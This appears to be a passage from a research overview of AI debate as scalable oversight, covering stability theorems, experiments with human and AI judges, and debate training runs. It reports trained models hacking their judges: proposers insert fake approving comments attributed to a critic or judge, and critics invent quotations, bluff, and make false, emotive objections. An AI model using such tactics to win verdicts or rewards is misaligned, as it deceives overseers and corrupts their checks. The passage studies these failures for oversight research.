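Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, so she has to know something that he missed in his estimates. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a human checks it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

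An honest Alice can do better if Bob gives low estimates to subclaims she knows are true. She can pick one and follow it down until Bob contradicts his earlier estimate or a human confirms the claim. The available reward grows with each round, so catching him late makes up for what she lost earlier.

An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she can correctly answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

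For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour. That gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of claims that must all be true is much less stable. A single error breaks it, so ρ equals the number of claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments among those likely to be stable. This is plausible when many pieces of evidence point the same way, but it doesn't fit the contract dispute described earlier. There, the company may leave early only if clause 14 permits it, the initial period has ended and the delivery counts as accepted, so one missing certificate could change the answer.

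If no stable argument exists, Bob can still defeat false claims, but Alice may be unable to win with a true one. This makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest instead having a computer check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step.

Even with a stable argument, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the proof's bound on what he needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. The results are mathematical proofs, and no one has yet shown that language models trained under these rules behave as predicted.

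### Challenging arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limitations while handling the same class of stable problems. In its protocol, after Alice splits her claim, Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses, or choose a subclaim for the next round.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers on a topic support her claim, when no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it must then be misrepresented, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she had claimed the support of 50 papers out of 99, one misrepresented paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too delicate.

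Bob's chance of catching a lie over several rounds is the product of his chances in each round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it in a single debate, so about 3,000 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. By comparison, a full search of a five-round tree with 99 subclaims at every split would cover about 9.5 billion endpoints.

Each debater here is guaranteed to do best by being honest on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them. Handling more delicate arguments would therefore require some assumption about how people judge.

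The calculation also assumes that the human never errs on the final subclaim. If she wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would appear to have been caught about 30 times in 3,000 debates, whereas a lying Alice with a one-in-1,024 chance of exposure would actually be caught about three times. Asking several people would reduce random mistakes, but a dishonest Bob who knew about a systematic error could steer the debate towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) list systematic human errors among the problems that future protocols need to address.

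## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

If lies are easier to refute than to tell, judges should become more accurate as both debaters become more persuasive, because the side with the true answer gains more from the extra skill. Researchers have tested this with debaters they prompted or selected for persuasiveness but did not train. The clearest support comes from experiments in which debaters had read a text the judge could not see and could prove that their quotations from it were genuine. When judges could see the whole problem or already had opinions about it, debate helped some judges but not others. Most of those experiments did not compare more persuasive debaters with less persuasive ones.

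### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The usual test uses hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. She therefore knows less than the debaters, but the researchers can still check her verdict.

In the first attempts, debate did not make judges more accurate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, tested one written argument for each answer, and a second study that year added a round of counter-arguments. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after consultancies. Michael and colleagues found no advantage over consultancy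 with AI debaters, which argued less well than the people did.

That contrast suggested that debate needs skilled debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied that skill in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were AI models that had read science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote an argument of at most 150 words, so the judge read at most 900 words from them. A consultant could write 300 words per round, which kept the amount of reading equal. A software tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

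To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several drafts of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Choosing from 16 drafts applies four bits of selection. Some debaters also revised their drafts in response to criticism. Khan and colleagues combined these methods with four language models to make 20 debaters, and measured each one's persuasiveness by how often it won in a tournament with an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo.

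The tournament results gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated d points above its opponent should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

The debater that human judges later faced, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 drafts, was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1. That corresponds to winning 69% of the time.

Each debater also had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Khan and colleagues then let each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the AI judge was more accurate when the copies were more persuasive. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selection helped them most when they were defending a wrong answer.

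With the 16-draft debaters, the AI judge was right 76% of the time after debates, compared with 54% after consultancies and 48% with the question alone. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with the question alone.

The evidence that persuasiveness helped the human judges is weaker. People judging debates in which one of two lower-rated models argued against a copy of itself were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But their accuracy was almost the same for both models, although the models' ratings were 139 points apart. Those ratings came from AI judges, so they are only a rough guide to what persuades people. The questions also differed from those in the main experiment and may have been harder.

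More skilled debaters could prevent many of the remaining mistakes. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 26% it had not responded properly to its opponent. The judge's mistaken intuition contributed to only 5%. In consultancies, 74% of the mistakes occurred because the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer.

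The advantage of arguing for the correct answer may come partly from how companies had trained these models, which often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by using wrong answers that were plausible given the story, but a debater with no reluctance to lie might defend wrong answers better than theirs did.

### Quotations and prose

Because the passage is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by showing her facts she lacks. The quotation tool also limits how they can lie. When Khan and colleagues removed it and left only the arguments, the AI judge became less accurate because debaters could lie about the story more easily. The judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

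So the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side on balance, even in the setting where more persuasive debaters improved accuracy. This comparison used only an AI judge. Human judges seem to have been wary of the prose. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Results are more mixed when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used AI judges on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than consultancy, but on the tasks with no hidden text it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

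The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. In most of them, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model that would have answered correctly if asked must then argue for the wrong answer, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Comparing debate with a judge who works alone shows whether reading the arguments improves the judge's accuracy at all.

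### A critic whose claims the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues used neither hidden text nor assigned sides. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree. Neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A weaker AI judge sees the whole problem and rules the solution right or wrong. The consultancy condition has a proposer but no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all of which a computer can mark.

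They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for the verdict "wrong" combines the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that were correct with the share of wrong solutions that the judge caught. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "wrong" and "right". If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The table gives the gain from adding a critic. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

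| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
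| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen models.

Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone can't explain where debate helped. Debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the problem and solution alone. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those pairings also did less checking of their own when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead of testing it.

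*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a debate in which a critic helped the judge reject a faulty program. The task was to build a tree of n connected points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a case with three points, where the total must be at least 5. The program would have accepted a total of 3, so the judge rejected the program.

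In one failed debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the program gave a wrong result when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, although no such code existed, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. Where debate helped, judges who saw that message without the later rebuttals reached the same verdict as they did with the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals may still matter while debaters are being trained. They also regard their explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. The two pairings in which the critic had no advantage were also the two in which the judge failed to check, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

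### Judges with beliefs of their own

Human judges may hold firm views before a debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They gave a verdict, questioned one AI adviser (a consultancy) or two (a debate) over three rounds, and gave a second verdict. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. The experiment included 448 sessions of each kind.

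| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The lead was larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy made them less accurate.

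The danger of hearing only one side was clearest when a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49% of these judges, and 40% of the mainstream judges among them, kept the right answer. Compared with consultancy, debate made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer, but it did not correct mistaken judges significantly more often, whether their initial confidence was low, moderate or high.

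The same pattern appears in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a later experiment in which Carro and colleagues recruited people to judge statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Nobody had a hidden text or a tool for verifying quotations. The analysis covers 507 people in five conditions, 92 of whom judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again.

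The 92 people who saw a debate went from 41.3% correct before it to 57.6% after it, while the 80 who saw a consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the people who began with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 corrected it after a debate and 16 of 39 after a consultancy. Of those who began with the right answer, 4 of 38 abandoned it after a debate and 18 of 41 after a consultancy.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate condition.

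The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate left people more accurate than consultancy is weaker. The gap of about nine points between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance with so few people. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Within that group, accuracy among people who began with a false general belief about the topic rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

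The rules may have handicapped the dishonest debaters, because each had to keep its arguments consistent with a sweeping falsehood. In one debate, the falsehood was that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which the honest side could rebut by pointing to Concorde. A debater free to choose its own lie could pick one that is harder to expose.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

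### AI systems as judges

The same debates helped AI judges much less. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no instructions about what to believe, five commercial models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before the debates, and only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. None of the three small open models improved, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. With a true belief, it went from 91% to 93%. Both times, it moved slightly further towards the assigned belief after the debate, although these changes could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 4% to 20%. The prompt also told the models to change their minds if given strong reasons,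 so they may have been balancing two instructions as much as weighing evidence.

In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, AI judges did better than human judges when instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge may explain some of these differences. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to its debaters to benefit from debate, and that the small open models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. Human judges presumably faced the largest gap and still improved,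 so a single scale of ability can't account for the results.

A simpler explanation is that the strong AI judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debate could add little. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the AI judges had not read the story and so could not know what happened in it.

### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After 216 people had judged separately, the researchers combined their verdicts into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. When votes were weighted by stated confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With equal votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighting produced a net gain of only two correct groups out of 72.

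Most of the improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. In the conditions the voters were drawn from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. A majority of three independent judges at that level would be right 63% of the time, close to what the groups achieved. Voting helps more when the individual judges are good. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, individual human judges were right 88% of the time, and confidence-weighted voting raised accuracy to 95–98%.

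Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, 63.0% of people in the human discussion groups had the right answer. After three to ten minutes of discussion, 62.2% did. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, people discussed the question with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes in accuracy were within the range of chance.

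Discussion among AI judges sometimes led those in the minority to abandon a correct answer. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies true general beliefs and others false ones. The copies read a debate, answered, and then exchanged arguments. In panels of three, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

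The correct minority judges gave up their views more often even though they had reported higher confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may have been more persuasive in these discussions, or that the copies with false beliefs may have held to their instructions more firmly.

Requiring panels of three to reach a consensus made minority judges change their answers more often, 53.8% of the time compared with 25.1% without the requirement. It also lowered the accuracy of panels in which most judges held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

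Panels that mixed different AI models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time, while mistaken minorities corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas caused this. Carro and colleagues do not report a comparable result for minorities of human judges.

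### How persuasive were the debaters?

These experiments provide limited evidence about persuasiveness because few of them varied it. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with weaker AI ones, and Kenton and colleagues compared stronger models with weaker ones. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout. Elasky and colleagues measured how well a critic detects errors, which is a different skill from persuading a judge. Carro and colleagues inferred their debaters' persuasiveness from benchmark scores and from earlier evidence that more capable Claude models are more persuasive, rather than measuring it.

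None of the studies used a debater that anyone had shown to be superhuman at persuading human judges in a debate. Elasky and colleagues did use Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that out-persuaded expert humans in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, in one of their pairings. But its judge was another AI model, and it was giving its own opinion of a puzzle, not defending an assigned falsehood.

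Khan and colleagues' selection of drafts remains the most direct test, and one of its results supports an optimistic reading. The link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy was weaker when the model that picked the drafts was different from the judge. If selection had worked mainly by finding the judge's weaknesses, using the same model for both roles should have made the verdicts less accurate.

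But the researchers had already blocked some of the ways a debater could win without being right. GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers enforced word limits. AI judges also favoured answers in certain positions, so the researchers had the judge assess each debate twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. These remedies worked because the researchers knew about both biases, and a debater with more practice against the same judge might find other biases to exploit.

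## What happens when debaters are trained to win over a fixed judge?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but Khan and colleagues, like most later experimenters, did not train the debaters. A few research groups have now rewarded debaters for winning over a judge that does not change during training. In their experiments, adding an opponent usually made the judge more accurate or the answers better, but some trained critics also learned to mislead the judge.

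### Why training is a harder test

Choosing among drafts can only find arguments that the model was already fairly likely to write, whereas training changes which arguments are likely. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that tricks the judge. A set of 16 drafts has about a 1.6% chance of including it. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses the phrase, the model will use it about half the time after ten rounds. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, give this as a reason why experiments without training can miss what training would produce.

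Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A trick that works on one question may also work on many others. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that learning to convince a judge generalised more easily than learning to solve mathematics problems. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while each problem needs different mathematics.

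The earlier experiments mostly measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. When debate is used to train a model, the accuracy of the model's own answers matters more, because a company would probably use the trained model without an opponent or a judge.

### Training on short stories

In its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt at debate training that did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report an improvement, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had read a story and the judge saw only their arguments and quotations.

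Arnesen and colleagues used copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters as the debaters. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, partly because the standard version sided with an untrained consultant 72% of the time.

At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge became in that debater's answer. They trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence. They trained a consultant in a similar way, but without an opponent.

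The trained debater beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained version debated. Training also made the consultant more convincing. The judge sided with it about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

The debater learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and in the second speech of its final version, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. Versions of the debater that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge they were trained with.

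Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from showing the judge arguments for both answers. Refutation, which Irving and colleagues expected to protect the judge, contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 68% of the time after consultancies. It was right 75% of the time when it read consultants' speeches for both answers side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's speech.

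### Training on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used problems that the judge could see in full. They trained models of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a variant of RLHF in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The models in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

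The researchers compared four arrangements:

- **No critic.** A proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Critic.** A critic reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- **Critic and rebuttal.** The proposer also replies to the critique before the judge decides.
- **Verified answers.** A program compares the proposer's answer with the known one, and there is no judge.

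One model played both proposer and critic and learned from both roles. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and each role's reward was the fraction in its favour. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Except in the last arrangement, the researchers used the known answers only to measure results.

They tracked the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

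MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and an MCC of 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance.

Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.63. If the proposer learns to make everything sound convincing, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The proposer's success rate would rise from 75% to 94%, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 74% and its MCC to 0.29. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking.

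Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to add comments that approved its own work, written as if by the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

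In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon, so the correct count is 704. The proposer's solution included imagined comments from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the argument easy to follow, and the real judge accepted the answer.

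With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Arrangement | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% |
| Critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on verified answers, but the gain was only about two percentage points. The statistical test treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so it overstates how certain the gain is.

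The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because on a task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. But the comparison may overstate debate's advantage. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could have delayed some of the hacking.

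Kenton and colleagues also matched earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other and saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. Debaters in both roles seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training.

The critic's rewards affected its behaviour more than its instructions did. The usual prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some of its objections were sound. In one case, the proposer had minimised an expression by assuming a value that no three positive numbers could produce, and the critic pointed this out in under 100 words. Others were quibbles about the wording of a problem, and these rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

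Training with rewards also overrode an instruction to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, but its accuracy rose during training to roughly the usual peak. They think solving the problem was the easier way to win. They consider this a mild test, since a model made deceptive by earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Word limits and weaker judges

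The main runs limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but did not limit the proposer's solutions. In preliminary runs without limits, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Human readers may have a similar bias. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

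All three limits produced similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game. Short limits also have a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain clearly.

Kenton and colleagues had the proposer write its solution as short numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. This shows that short pieces don't protect a judge who reads them all together. It doesn't test low-bandwidth amplification, which also relies on short text, because one judge read all the steps.

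The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals, and easily swayed the judge.

Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the standard judge reached with a critic alone. With the standard judge, a rebuttal brought no further benefit. The proposer's rebuttals fell short of honest debate, since they also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

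Another experiment suggests that the judge limits how much a truthful critic can achieve. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the researchers rewarded it for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

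### Critics that learned to make false objections

Wells and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-30B on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. In one version of the debate, the critic spoke once, after the proposer. In the other, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Two comparison runs had no critic; one used rewards from the judge, and the other rewarded verified answers.

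The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on verified answers. With the Qwen judge, which could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, the results of the different training methods were hard to tell apart.

In the longer debates, however, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often began by saying the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

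The proposer could still improve because training depends on which answers earn more reward, not on how many the judge accepts. Suppose a hostile critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones. The judge is then mistaken about most right answers, but still accepts 10% of them and only 4% of wrong ones, so training continues to favour right answers. In self-play, though, training also teaches the model to make false objections.

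Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if its objection is dishonest, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising objections that the proposer can show to be false, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. Their results come from a single run of each arrangement, and they put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the runs without a critic.

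### Selecting critiques without training

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) used a cheaper substitute for training to find out whether the critic needs to improve at all. The method works as follows:

1. A model writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge estimates the probability that a solution is right after reading it with each critique.
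3. The researchers calculate the result if the critic picks the most damaging of, say, ten critiques.
4. They then calculate which solution the proposer would pick if it wanted the one that best survives those critiques.

This lets the researchers strengthen the proposer and the critic separately. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The main experiments covered 28 questions, including programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

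Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming tasks but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking on programs and proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to overall accuracy. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

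In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary critiques produced a large gain, while picking the harshest critique added little in most cases. So the extra critiques helped mainly by making the judge's estimate less noisy.

Selection did help on some questions, where better critics more often found a case the program got wrong. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. Another claimed the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate was zero.

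The true value is 5. The first step reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more on average. The second critic was right that the formula fails but wrong about the number, and the judge did not catch the mistake. A judge that misses such an error may also accept a false objection that rests on bad arithmetic.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
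|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programs, puzzles and proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among drafts |
| Length of critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens (nearly 600 words) | One to three paragraphs |

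Both reinforcement learning studies found that debate can improve a proposer's answers, but they reached different conclusions about whether the judge stays reliable. This may be partly because their tasks differed in difficulty. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had almost mastered its problems before training began, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write. If 90% of solutions are right, an honest critic wins only one time in ten with an accurate judge, so a critic has much more to gain from false objections. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong when accuracy peaked.

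The judge and the length of the critiques probably matter too. Kenton and colleagues' critic turned to bluffing when they weakened the judge, and dominated the game when they removed the word limits. Under those conditions, their findings look much like those of Wells and colleagues. Speaking last can't explain the disagreement by itself, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two designs, so their relative importance is unknown.

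Debate had no clear advantage when one Qwen model judged another, possibly because the critic and judge were equally able, as they were in the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found little or no benefit. But they did not study training, and a critic's honesty can change during training even if its ability to spot errors does not.

The findings on fixed critics are harder to reconcile. Arcadia Alignment got nearly all its gains from a critic it did not optimise. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training a proposer against a fixed critic worked no better than training with no critic. The results may differ because a proposer in training can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while selecting among 10 or 20 drafts is unlikely to find it. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its selection may have been too weak to show the value of a better critic. It had also turned off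 the debaters' private reasoning to save money. As a result, critics sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, which could make the judge distrust them.

### AI judges and checkable answers

All the judges in these experiments were AI models, and no comparable training run against human judges is known. One obstacle is the number of verdicts required. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps required 51,200 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, human judges would need more than 8,500 hours.

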